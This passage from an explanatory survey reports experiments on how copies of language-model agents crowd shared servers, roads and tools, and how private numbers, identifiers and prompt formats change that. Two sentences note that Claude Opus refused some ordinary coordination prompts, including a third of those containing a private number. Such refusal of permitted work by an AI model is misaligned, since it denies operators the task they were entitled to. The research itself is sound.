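Changing the format of a description can align agents even without a payoff. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 agents moved around a circle for 100 steps. At each step, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to move forward, move back or stay. It had no goal and no instruction to join the others.

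Some agents read six numbers that summarized the overall pattern, and others read a histogram with 24 bins. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at nearly the same position in all 12 runs that combined the summary with positive coupling, which means that a forward choice moves an agent forward. They did so in none of the runs with histograms. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents instead gathered in all runs with histograms and in none with the summary when each choice moved them by the larger of the two distances tested.

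The information missing from the summary does not fully explain the effect. When the researchers showed GPT the same positions in two histograms with identical values but different bin labels, its action probabilities differed by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Repeating the same prompt gave a difference of 0.09.

The result suggests that an operator who changes the format of a load report should test the whole group again, even if the figures are the same. It does not show that histograms would prevent crowding on roads or servers, because the agents had no payoff and gathering neither helped nor hurt them.

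### When public information helps

The split into bias and variation implies that a public message helps if it brings the average share of agents at each pool closer to the efficient share without making the response much less steady. Travel times helped GPT-5.4 mini agents by lowering the share that chose the less crowded road from 96% to 69%. The warning hurt because agents who got only the tip were already close to an even split. The same discouraging message could therefore help a group that follows tips too readily and harm one that is already balanced or cautious.

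A report is safest when only a few agents act on it before the next update. If they all act on it at once, they are less likely to overshoot when their habits vary, as the human players' did, because they respond to the same report in different ways. Agents that share a model are more likely to react alike, and so to overshoot.

A public forecast also has to remain true after agents react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this is possible under fairly general conditions. Suppose an operator announces that a share q of agents will choose road B, and a share R(q) then chooses it. If R changes without jumps as q rises from 0 to 1, then R(q) = q for at least one value of q, and announcing that value gives a correct forecast. But if almost all agents take B when q is below one half and almost all avoid it when q is above, there may be no such value, because R drops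 abruptly at one half. Arthur's bar has this problem when everyone shares the forecast.

A forecast can be accurate and still lead to long trips. If agents believed that only 4% would take road B, and 4% did, the average trip would take about 94 minutes. The operator needs a forecast that is both accurate and close to an even split. To find one, it would have to measure how the actual group responds to different announcements, and measure again whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes.

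## Private information that lets similar agents choose differently

Copies of one model that receive the same prompt all choose a given server with the same probability, and training has not matched that probability to the servers' capacities. To spread out, the copies must randomize at a suitable rate or have different inputs or roles. Private information gives them different inputs, and it doesn't have to be about the servers. An arbitrary number can be enough if the model's choice depends on it.

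### A server that recovers before its status report does

The server study by Ezaki and colleagues shows when identical inputs do damage. Sixteen agents have one job each. In each of four rounds, numbered 0 to 3, an agent can send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Jobs unfinished after round 3 expire. Server A is down in rounds 0 and 1, then processes up to six jobs a round. Server B processes up to two jobs in every round. All agents read the same capacity report, which is two rounds old, so in rounds 2 and 3 it still lists A's capacity as zero.

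All 16 jobs can be finished on time, but a group that used only server B would finish just eight on time. To do better, the agents have to discover that server A is available again, act on that discovery and divide their requests between the servers. The researchers tested each step separately.

For discovery, the researchers added 69 words to the prompt explaining that A might start at zero, could recover once to six and would then stay there. The addition didn't specify when A would recover or tell agents to explore. In one version, GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of deadlines without these words and 7% with them. A 73-word reminder of rules already in the prompt lowered the miss rate only to 52%, so the extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

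The researchers then gave every group the same history by using code to send all agents to B in the first two rounds. The 12 agents with unfinished jobs then chose freely in round 2. Without the description of a possible recovery, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. When the description was included, the results depended heavily on the layout of the capacity report. About 1% of agents tried A after reading a compact report with one timestamp, compared with 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents after reading an expanded report with a separate timestamp for each server.

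Almost all the Haiku agents found the recovered server, so they crowded it. Their groups completed 6.1 of the eight jobs possible in that round. The Luna groups completed 7.5 because many of their agents still went to B.

To test whether agents act on a discovery, the code sent one agent to A in round 2 and the other 11 to B. Three jobs finished, leaving nine agents for the last round, as in the position analysed in earlier sections. Each group made its last decision both with and without a public record of the success at A. When agents also had the description of a possible recovery, the record raised the share choosing A by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku.

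The record helped because it was newer than the capacity report. When the researchers shortened the report's delay to one round, agents could read in the report that A was back, and the record's effect shrank by 46 points for Luna and 71 for Haiku.

### Dividing the demand

Only the last step failed. Ezaki and colleagues ran the final round with five models, using 24 groups of nine agents per condition. The best possible result is eight jobs, and the independent-choice benchmark is 7.40.

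| Model | Requests to A with the record (of 216) | Jobs without the record | Jobs with the record | Jobs with the record and a private number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record alone, no model reached 7.40. Four of the five sent all or nearly all their requests to A and left B's two places empty. Opus refused to answer in the remaining four cases, which counted as waiting. Gemini agents instead sent 147 of 216 requests to B, the smaller server. Almost all Gemini groups used both servers but still lost jobs.

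Correct information helped Sol a lot, because nearly all its agents went to B without it. For the other models, the record mostly moved the crowd or left it where it was. Without the record, a model's choices also vary between runs. The share of Luna agents choosing A ranged from 27% to 52% across four runs of the same test.

The agents all chose before seeing any result, so they could not have been following each other. Ezaki and colleagues checked whether separate answers to one prompt behave like independent draws. For each of 72 final-round conditions, they estimated the probabilities of A, B and waiting from 11 groups, then predicted how many jobs the twelfth would complete if its agents chose independently. The predicted and actual averages were both 5.03 jobs.

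The equilibrium models in earlier sections assume that agents choose independently. Average completions here are consistent with that assumption, though checking only averages could miss subtler dependence between the agents' choices. The agents fail because the probability they share is far from the one that suits the capacities.

### Revealing the number of competitors

Since the agents' prompts left out the number still competing, Ezaki and colleagues repeated the final round with a line stating that nine agents remained. Haiku agents chose A every time, with or without this line. For Luna, the effect depended on the layout of the capacity report:

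| Report layout | Luna agents choosing A, count hidden | Luna agents choosing A, count shown | Jobs, count hidden | Jobs, count shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 71% | 92% | 7.67 | 6.75 |
| Expanded | 100% | 80% | 6.00 | 7.42 |

Averaged over the two layouts, the number of competitors had no effect on how often Luna agents chose A. This number is public information, so it can move the agents' shared probability closer to the ideal or further away, but it cannot make one agent act differently from another.

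### The same numbers, grouped differently

A private random number can lead similar agents to choose differently, even without instructions. In a separate test, the researchers added one field to each Sol agent's prompt, a random number between 0 and 1 labelled as a private draw. Without the number, every agent chose A in all 24 groups, and each group completed six jobs. When the number was added, only two groups chose A unanimously, and the average rose to 7.50 jobs.

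No Sol agent with a number below 0.7 chose B, but 44 of the 66 with higher numbers did. The lowest number among the agents that chose B was 0.77. Server A has 75% of the total capacity, so Sol may have been dividing the range of numbers roughly in proportion to capacity. But some agents with numbers as high as 0.99 still chose A, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether the cutoff moves when the capacities change.

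The number might have helped simply because any number in the prompt makes Sol's answers more varied. To test this, the researchers generated 24 numbers and used each nine times. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number. In the other, the researchers distributed the numbers so that no two agents in a group had the same one. Both conditions therefore used exactly the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

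| Model | Jobs with no number | Jobs with one number per group | Jobs with different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol agents chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when groups shared a number and in 158 when they did not, so an evaluator who measured only individual agents' choices would see almost no difference. At that rate of about 74%, a group whose members always chose alike would complete 0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 ≈ 5.0 jobs on average, whereas independent agents would complete 7.4. The actual averages were close to these figures, at 5.12 with a shared number and 7.25 without one.

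Sol did worse with a shared number than with no number. Seventeen groups sent every request to A, as they would have without a number. The other seven sent most requests to B and completed only two to four jobs.

Haiku agents ignored the number, and Luna's small gain was not statistically significant. The researchers left Opus out of this comparison. In the five-model test, it had refused a third of the requests that contained a private number. Each model therefore has to be tested to see whether a given input makes its agents choose differently.

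An explicit rule made Haiku use its number. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and left the others free, Haiku groups rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs. Luna groups fell from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the free agents also chose B. In a later test that also revealed the number of competitors, the same rule raised Luna's result from 7.12 to 7.67. The effect of a rule that covers only some agents thus depends on what the others do.

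### When concentration costs nothing

Sending every request to one server wastes capacity only if that server cannot finish the jobs in time. Let n be the number of unfinished jobs, a and b the capacities of the two servers, and h the number of rounds left. The group can finish at most min(n, h(a + b)) jobs, and it finishes min(n, ha) if everyone always chooses A. The avoidable loss is the difference between the two. Ezaki and colleagues tested this formula by changing one condition at a time, with the success record visible to all agents:

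| Setting | Most jobs possible | Jobs if all choose A | Loss, Haiku | Loss, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, A takes six, one round left | 8 | 6 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| A takes only three | 5 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Only six jobs left | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds left | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku agents chose A every time in all four settings, and two jobs were lost in two of the settings and none in the others. An operator with spare capacity or generous deadlines may have no reason to break up a unanimous group. Unanimity can still delay jobs. With two rounds left, three jobs wait for the second round if every agent goes to A first, but only one waits if the agents fill both servers.

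When server A could take only three jobs, sharing the correct record reduced the number of jobs Luna groups completed from 4.71 to 3.75. The record led 91% of agents to choose A, which had room for only a third of them.

### Identifiers as a hidden source of randomness

Agents often receive identifiers, such as record numbers or account codes, for reasons unrelated to coordination. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested how such identifiers affect a group that needs to split. Four agents each decided, without communicating, whether to participate. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f is the share that participated and q = 1/3 is the target share.

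As in a congestion game, some agents have to participate while others with the same instructions stay out. This isn't strictly a congestion game, because the agents share one loss and participation has no individual payoff. The prompt didn't ask for random choices or give the size of the group.

If n agents participate independently, each with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)².

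The first term is the variance of f. One agent's choice has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent choices divides this by n. The second term is the squared distance between the average participation rate and the target. For four independent agents with p = q = 1/3, the loss is 1/18, or about 0.056. If all four always choose alike, averaging no longer reduces the variance, and the loss rises to p(1 − p) ≈ 0.222. The loss falls to (1/4 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.007 if exactly one agent always participates, which requires agreed roles.

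The researchers first gave single agents random 128-bit identifiers, written as 32 hexadecimal digits. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning on, and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly acted as if they divided the identifier by its largest possible value and participated if the result was below q. Under this rule, when q = 1/3, an agent participates if its identifier starts with a digit from 0 to 4 and doesn't if it starts with 6 or higher. No prompt suggested the rule, and GPT-6 Sol didn't follow it without reasoning.

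When each agent had its own random identifier or random number, Sol and Gemini groups had losses between 0.041 and 0.051, about the same as with independent draws. When all four agents saw the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed about the same, but all four made the same choice in 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups, compared with about 20% if they had chosen independently at the same rates. Losses rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, higher than the 0.111 loss if nobody had ever participated.

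Without any identifier, 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected from independent choices, so identical prompts alone did not cause the agreement seen with a shared identifier. The shared identifier acted as a common random signal that led the agents in a group to the same choice.

Giving each agent a different identifier can also fail. Many databases use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so that records sort by date. The researchers gave each agent a different identifier of this kind, all created in the same millisecond. Their identical leading digits made every identifier about 1/157 of the maximum, far below 1/3. Participation rose to 95% for Sol and 93% for Gemini, with losses of 0.385 and 0.368. The agents' individual probabilities had all shifted in the same direction, whereas agents with a shared identifier had all followed the same random draw.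 A test for unanimity alone could not distinguish these two failures.

A further test supports the explanation. Ezaki and colleagues gave single Sol agents identifiers created in 2016, 2026 or 2036, with targets between 1/120 and 1/220. The agents participated 95% of the time when the creation date put the identifier below the target, and 0.5% of the time when it did not.

Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 did not work as a substitute for assigning them roles. Sol agents numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively. The researchers had wrongly expected the agents to treat these numbers as very small values, as they did with the time-ordered identifiers.

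Telling agents to choose randomly helped only partly. In one test, agents in each group shared an identifier, and the prompt told each agent to participate with probability 1/3, independently of the others. The agents still all made the same choice in 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups, compared with 18% and 40% expected by chance. With the same instruction but no identifier, Sol agents participated only 3% of the time and Gemini agents never did. Both models apparently needed something in the prompt to use as a source of randomness.

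The field's label also matters. When the shared identifier was labelled as belonging to a record instead of the agent, 59% of Sol groups were unanimous, while Gemini agents mostly stopped participating. When the prompt contained both a shared record identifier and the agent's own, agents of both models used their own, and losses stayed near those with private identifiers alone. At least for these two models, an operator can therefore reduce the losses from a shared identifier by adding a private one.

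Agents built on different models may not be independent either. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. The researchers did not test groups that mix models. They ran each study only once, mostly with one wording. The companies may also change the models without notice.

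### Learning different responses to one signal

A shared number is harmful when every agent applies the same rule to it, but it can help agents with different rules, as Cavagna's invented histories did in the minority game. That result directly inspired the algorithm in Cigler and Faltings's *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014). Its agents start with the same program and develop different rules by trial and error.

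Their setting has N agents and C radio channels, with at least as many agents as channels. If two or more agents transmit on one channel, all of them fail and pay a cost. This is harsher than the server game, where a crowded server still completes as many jobs as it can. In every round, all agents see the same random whole number between 0 and K − 1. The number has nothing to do with the channels and could come from a clock or the decimals of a stock price. Each agent keeps a private table with one row per signal value, and the algorithm works as follows:

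1. At the start, each agent fills every row of its table with a randomly chosen channel.
2. In each round, the agent looks up the row for the current signal. If the row contains a channel, it transmits there.
3. If the transmission succeeds, the agent keeps the row. If it collides with another, the agent changes the row to "stay quiet" with probability p and otherwise keeps it.
4. If the row already contains "stay quiet", the agent listens to a random channel instead. If that channel is free, the agent enters it in the row. If not, the row stays as it is.

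Suppose two agents share one channel, the signal is 3, and each agent backs off after a collision with probability p = 1/2. Both transmit and collide. With probability 1/2, exactly one of them backs off. From then on, that agent stays quiet whenever the signal is 3 and the other transmits. With probability 1/4, neither backs off, and they collide again the next time the signal is 3. With probability 1/4, both back off, later find the channel free and both enter it again. This repeats until only one agent transmits when the signal is 3.

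The agents' random decisions to back off are private, and their tables store the results. The agents then no longer need to randomize. For each signal value, every channel ends up with exactly one user, which is a pure equilibrium. The whole arrangement is a correlated equilibrium like the one in the nine-agent game, except that no mediator sends instructions. Instead, all agents receive the same signal, and each looks up its own instruction in its table.

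Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected time to reach this state grows only polynomially with the number of channels and signal values, and with the logarithm of the number of agents. Simple random access never settles and successfully uses only about 37% of the channel slots.

More signal values make the result fairer, because each row has different winners. The researchers measure this with the Jain index, which is 1 if all agents get the same number of slots and C/N if the same C agents get them all. Its value is about

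CK / (CK + N − C).

With ten agents, two channels and one signal value, the index is 0.2, since two agents transmit every time and eight never do. With 36 signal values, it is 0.9. The researchers also tried two general-purpose learning rules. Both reached efficient outcomes, but without a signal the same few agents kept the channels permanently, like the regulars in the El Farol bar problem.

Tables with more rows take longer to learn, which matters when agents come and go. In simulations with 32 agents, one channel and 160 signal values, throughput fell to the level of random access when each agent had about a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of restarting with a fresh table, or about one restart in the group every 300 rounds. With 32 signal values, the group tolerated about ten times as many restarts. Noise reduced its throughput only once agents misread the signal about 10% of the time.

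Latecomers are harder to treat fairly. If newcomers to a single channel try to transmit on every signal value, the last quarter of agents to arrive can get about 4.5 times as many slots as the first quarter. If newcomers hold back in proportion to the number of agents already there, the last to arrive get only about a fifth as many slots as the first.

Cigler and Faltings report that Wang and colleagues used the method in a real wireless network in 2011, with the transmitted data as the signal, and achieved two to three times the throughput of random access. But the method depends on agents following the algorithm. An agent that never backs off would win its channel for every signal value, and the others would do better to give way. Cigler and Faltings suggest charging for use to prevent this.

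*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) describes a more general method in which each agent divides the range of a common random signal into equal intervals and learns an action for each interval. The method guarantees that the group spends most of its time in an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium, where no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

Language-model agents that make each choice in a fresh call, as in the server experiments, cannot use such tables unless their operator stores the results for them. If the agents have no separate memories, a common signal puts them in the same position as the Sol agents that received a shared number.

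### Taking turns in a simulated fishery

The designers of the channel algorithm wrote its rule for backing off. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) asked whether agents could find a use for a common signal without such a rule. They trained up to 64 agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which actions bring high rewards.

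The agents fish from one stock. In each round, each agent chooses its fishing effort, and the total catch depends on the combined effort and the size of the stock. At ordinary stock levels, halving the stock halves the catch from the same effort. After each round, the remaining fish reproduce. Crowding therefore lowers future rewards as well as current ones, and too much fishing can permanently destroy the stock.

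Each agent sees only its own past actions and rewards, not the fish stock or the other agents. Because nothing coordinates their choices, the agents may all fish heavily at the same time and exhaust the stock. They can avoid this by all holding back, but then they catch little.

The researchers then let all agents also observe a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, such as the date or time of day. They changed neither the rewards nor the learning algorithm. Agents could now learn to take turns, vary their fishing effort with the signal or leave the stock alone for a while. Total reward rose by 258% on average and by 3,306% in the best setting. The range of conditions in which the stock survived grew by 46% on average. When fish were scarce, agents learned 13% faster on average.

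The percentage gains in reward are large partly because groups without a signal can exhaust the stock and then earn almost nothing. The gains may be much smaller for servers, which start every round with full capacity no matter how crowded they were before. *Scalable Multi-agent Coordination and Resource Sharing* (Danassis, 2022) continues this work with methods for allocating and sharing resources among many agents.

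### The count that private randomness leaves open

Private numbers let similar agents choose differently, but they do not control how many agents choose each pool. In one of the server tests, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with private numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A. Sol and Haiku agents always followed this rule, yet only 13 of 24 groups completed all eight jobs. In the other 11 groups, too many or too few agents happened to have numbers below 0.22. The groups completed 7.46 jobs on average, and the expected average with newly drawn numbers is about 7.37.

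A better threshold would hardly help. If each agent goes to B with the ideal probability of about 0.26, exactly two or three agents go there in only 54% of rounds. B has a free place in another 28% of rounds, and A does in the remaining 18%. The resulting average of 7.40 jobs is the highest that identical agents can achieve in a single round if they draw their numbers independently and follow one rule. One of Sol's tests averaged 7.50 jobs only because its 24 groups happened to receive favourable numbers.

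The shortfall matters most when pools are small. In the earlier example with 900 agents, chance left hardly any places unused. With nine agents, an operator could close the gap by dealing each agent a different number from 1 to 9 and sending the holders of 1 and 2 to B. All eight jobs would then get done every time, but someone would have to know which agents are still waiting and deal the numbers, which amounts to assigning the jobs.

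## Shared models and shared training data

In the server experiments, every group consisted of copies of one model. In practice, agents that share a server or a tool may belong to different customers and run on different companies' models. How much these differences spread the agents out depends on what made them similar.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term can also cover agents that decide alike because their models are merely similar. Agents may decide alike for at least three reasons. They may run on the same model and so have the same probabilities for a given prompt. They may run on different models trained on much the same text. Or they may receive the same prompt, which can push even different models in one direction, as the traffic warning did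 with GPT, Claude and Gemini agents. An operator can easily change a prompt and can usually switch models, but cannot control what a developer trained a model on.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

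Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair in the wrong order makes a firm's own ranking half as likely, and the algorithm's ranking 0.46 times as likely. A firm therefore puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms do their own ranking, each hires someone worth 6.21 on average. If both use the algorithm, the average falls to 6.18, because the second firm to hire repeats the algorithm's mistakes, which an independent ranking might have corrected. But if only one firm went back to its own ranking, it would get 6.14, so both keep using the algorithm.

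The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare. The loss can be larger with shared servers and roads, because many agents may compete for the same resource at once.

### The cost of correlated choices

Suppose N agents each choose pool A with probability p. Count each agent's choice as 1 if it picks A and 0 if it doesn't, so that demand for A is the sum of these numbers. Each number has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation r, each pair's covariance is rp(1 − p). Here r is 0 if the agents choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of demand is

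Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

In the two-road game, the average trip takes 60 minutes plus 160 times the mean squared distance of a road's share from one half. If p = ½, this distance is the variance of demand divided by N², and the average trip takes

60 + 40(1 + (N − 1)r)/N minutes.

With 50 drivers this is 60.8 + 39.2r:

| Correlation between drivers | Typical deviation from 25 drivers per road | Average trip (minutes) |
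|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 60.8 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 64.7 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 25 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.02 roughly doubles the variance. If drivers are independent, the extra time shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but at r = 0.1 it never falls below four minutes, however large the group. In the earlier example with 900 agents, the same correlation would make demand typically vary by about 124 agents instead of 13, more than enough to leave places unused.

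Correlation can also be slightly negative. With 50 drivers and r = −1/49, the variance is zero and the split is always even. A mediator achieves this by assigning exactly 25 drivers to each road.

Agents can agree often without being correlated. If two agents each choose pool A over pool B with probability p, and their choices have correlation r, they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). This is about 90% for independent agents that each choose A 95% of the time, and also for agents that each choose A half the time with r = 0.8. To reduce crowding, the independent agents need to change how often they choose A, while the correlated agents need separate sources of randomness.

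The road experiment of Ezaki and colleagues shows both problems. Agents that received the warning shared a strong preference, which explains almost all the time they lost. Agents that received only the tip had little bias, but they lost about five times as much time through variation in their response as they would have with independent choices, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.08. This could happen without the calls to the model influencing each other, since all the agents' prompts changed with the previous day's traffic, which may have moved their probabilities up or down together.

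### Rewarding agents for being different

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can avoid each other's choices when they have a reason to. They asked people and language models 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was good enough. In the coordination treatment, participants earned a reward only if their answer matched another participant's. In the divergence treatment, they earned it only if their answer differed from the other participant's. The divergence treatment is a very small congestion game, with two agents and many possible answers that each have room for one agent.

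The researchers recruited 301 people, each of whom took part in one treatment. They also asked 16 models every question 50 times per treatment, in separate calls. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same.

| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 53% |
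| Divergence | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the reward, but when they were rewarded for giving different answers, copies of the same model still gave the same answer almost eight times as often as people did. Pairing different models removed two thirds of this agreement. Pairs of models that often agreed without any reward also tended to agree more often when rewarded for differing.

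The coordination and divergence prompts differed only in the reward rule, so comparing them best isolates that rule's effect. Both told the models to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not, so the fall from 58% to 27% may partly reflect the extra thinking.

Models varied widely. In the divergence treatment, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as in the picking treatment. Copies of o4-mini averaged 23.6 different answers in 50 attempts, compared with 19.5 from 50 people, but still agreed 14% of the time because they gave some answers much more often than others. Models that reason before answering generally did better at diverging. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

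Ballestero and colleagues explain why identical agents struggle to choose different answers. If two copies choose among n answers with the same probabilities, the chance that they agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%. It is lowest, at 1/n, when all answers are equally likely. A deterministic algorithm always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so two users who run it with that prompt always agree. They get the highest possible payoff when the task rewards matching and the lowest when it rewards differing. Greater intelligence does not help them differ if they still use the same deterministic algorithm and prompt.

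An agent that chooses uniformly at random from n options picks a different one from its partner with probability (n − 1)/n, even if the partner is trying to match it. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, this is 96%. In their written reasoning, the models more often looked for an obscure answer than a random one. This strategy fails if the other copy considers the same answer obscure.

The researchers also tried several changes to the divergence task:

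- **Temperature.** At the lowest temperature, agreement rose in all three treatments. At the highest it fell, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people still did better at giving different answers.
- **Listing answers first.** When the researchers asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement was 12% between copies and 4% between different models.
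- **Knowing about the copy.** Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy had little effect on average, although it helped models without reasoning.
- **Personas.** Giving copies the age, occupation and other traits of real participants brought their results closer to people's, but people still did much better.

The lists show that the models could produce plenty of answers and could have done better. Different instructions can also lead copies of one model to choose different answers. When one copy picked from a list and the other received the ordinary divergence prompt, they agreed only 4% of the time, compared with 12% when both picked from lists.

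### Similarity between developers

Different models agreed 9% of the time, less often than copies of the same model but more than twice as often as people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two models that know the right answer will both give it. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

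Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger one. On the smaller one, accuracy mattered more. According to the researchers' regression, two models from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Operators that each switch to the best available model may therefore make their agents more alike, even if they buy from different companies. The regression does not show that training data are responsible. As Kim and colleagues note, some wrong answers are closer to being right, and accurate models may give them more often for that reason.

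Their hiring simulation shows how such similarity could leave some shared options unchosen. Twenty firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Like the neglected server in the nine-agent game, these applicants received no requests while the firms competed for others. However, some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case similar rankings are not a fault.

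The evidence on open-ended requests is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 requests 50 times each and used another model to score how similar the responses were in meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

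But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of responses to one request that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains, but without a comparison to people it is unclear how unusual this is. They also show that changing the prompt can make responses more diverse.

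The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and found a river in 80.5%, a weaver in 13.6% and many rarer images. In a congestion game, the number of rare choices matters less than the share of agents that make the most popular one. If four out of five agents choose the same server, the remaining fifth cannot fill the other servers, however widely they spread.

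### Choosing among equivalent tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose among interchangeable tools, as they often must in practice. They put together ten groups of five tools from an online marketplace, such as five weather services. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

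Bias here is the share of choices that would have to move to another tool for all five to be equally popular. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always chooses the same tool. Bias towards positions in the list is measured the same way.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
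| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

The agents in this study received no reward for avoiding crowds and no information about how busy the tools were. The results therefore show the initial demand for each tool, and agents might spread out more evenly once they experience delays.

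If the agents did not adapt, their bias in choosing tools would cause lost work. Suppose many agents all run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and five tools of equal capacity can together handle exactly the number of requests the agents make. If each agent sees the tools in a random order, about 37% of requests would exceed a tool's capacity, and the same share of total capacity would go unused. If all agents see the same order, their preference for early positions can concentrate demand further. Shuffling the list separately for each agent removes that effect, but the preference for particular tools remains.

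Mixing models would help only somewhat, because GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the large Qwen3 model mostly favoured the same tools. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA had less similar preferences. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, but the measured features together explained less than 40% of the differences in popularity.

Blankenstein and colleagues reduced the bias by having a small model select the tools that could handle a request and a program then pick one of them at random. The small model missed about 11% of suitable tools but almost never included an unsuitable one. In a congestion game, this method would make the agents' final choices independent and give suitable tools roughly equal shares. If the tools had different capacities, the program would have to weight its random choice by capacity.

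### When agents should match

Similarity helps when agents gain from making the same choice, such as when they have to agree on a file format. In Ballestero and colleagues' coordination treatment, copies of one model matched more than twice as often as people, and even different models matched 53% of the time. The models changed their answers when they had to match. The number 1 made up 79% of their answers then, compared with about 6% when any number would do. A setting that makes agents better at matching can make them worse at spreading out. Lowering the temperature, for instance, increased agreement whether agents were rewarded for matching or for differing.

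Agents that share a limited resource may also need to be similar. A rule that assigns servers by private number, like the one Ezaki and colleagues tested, works as planned only if every agent applies it the same way. Copies of one model suit this well if the model follows the rule reliably.

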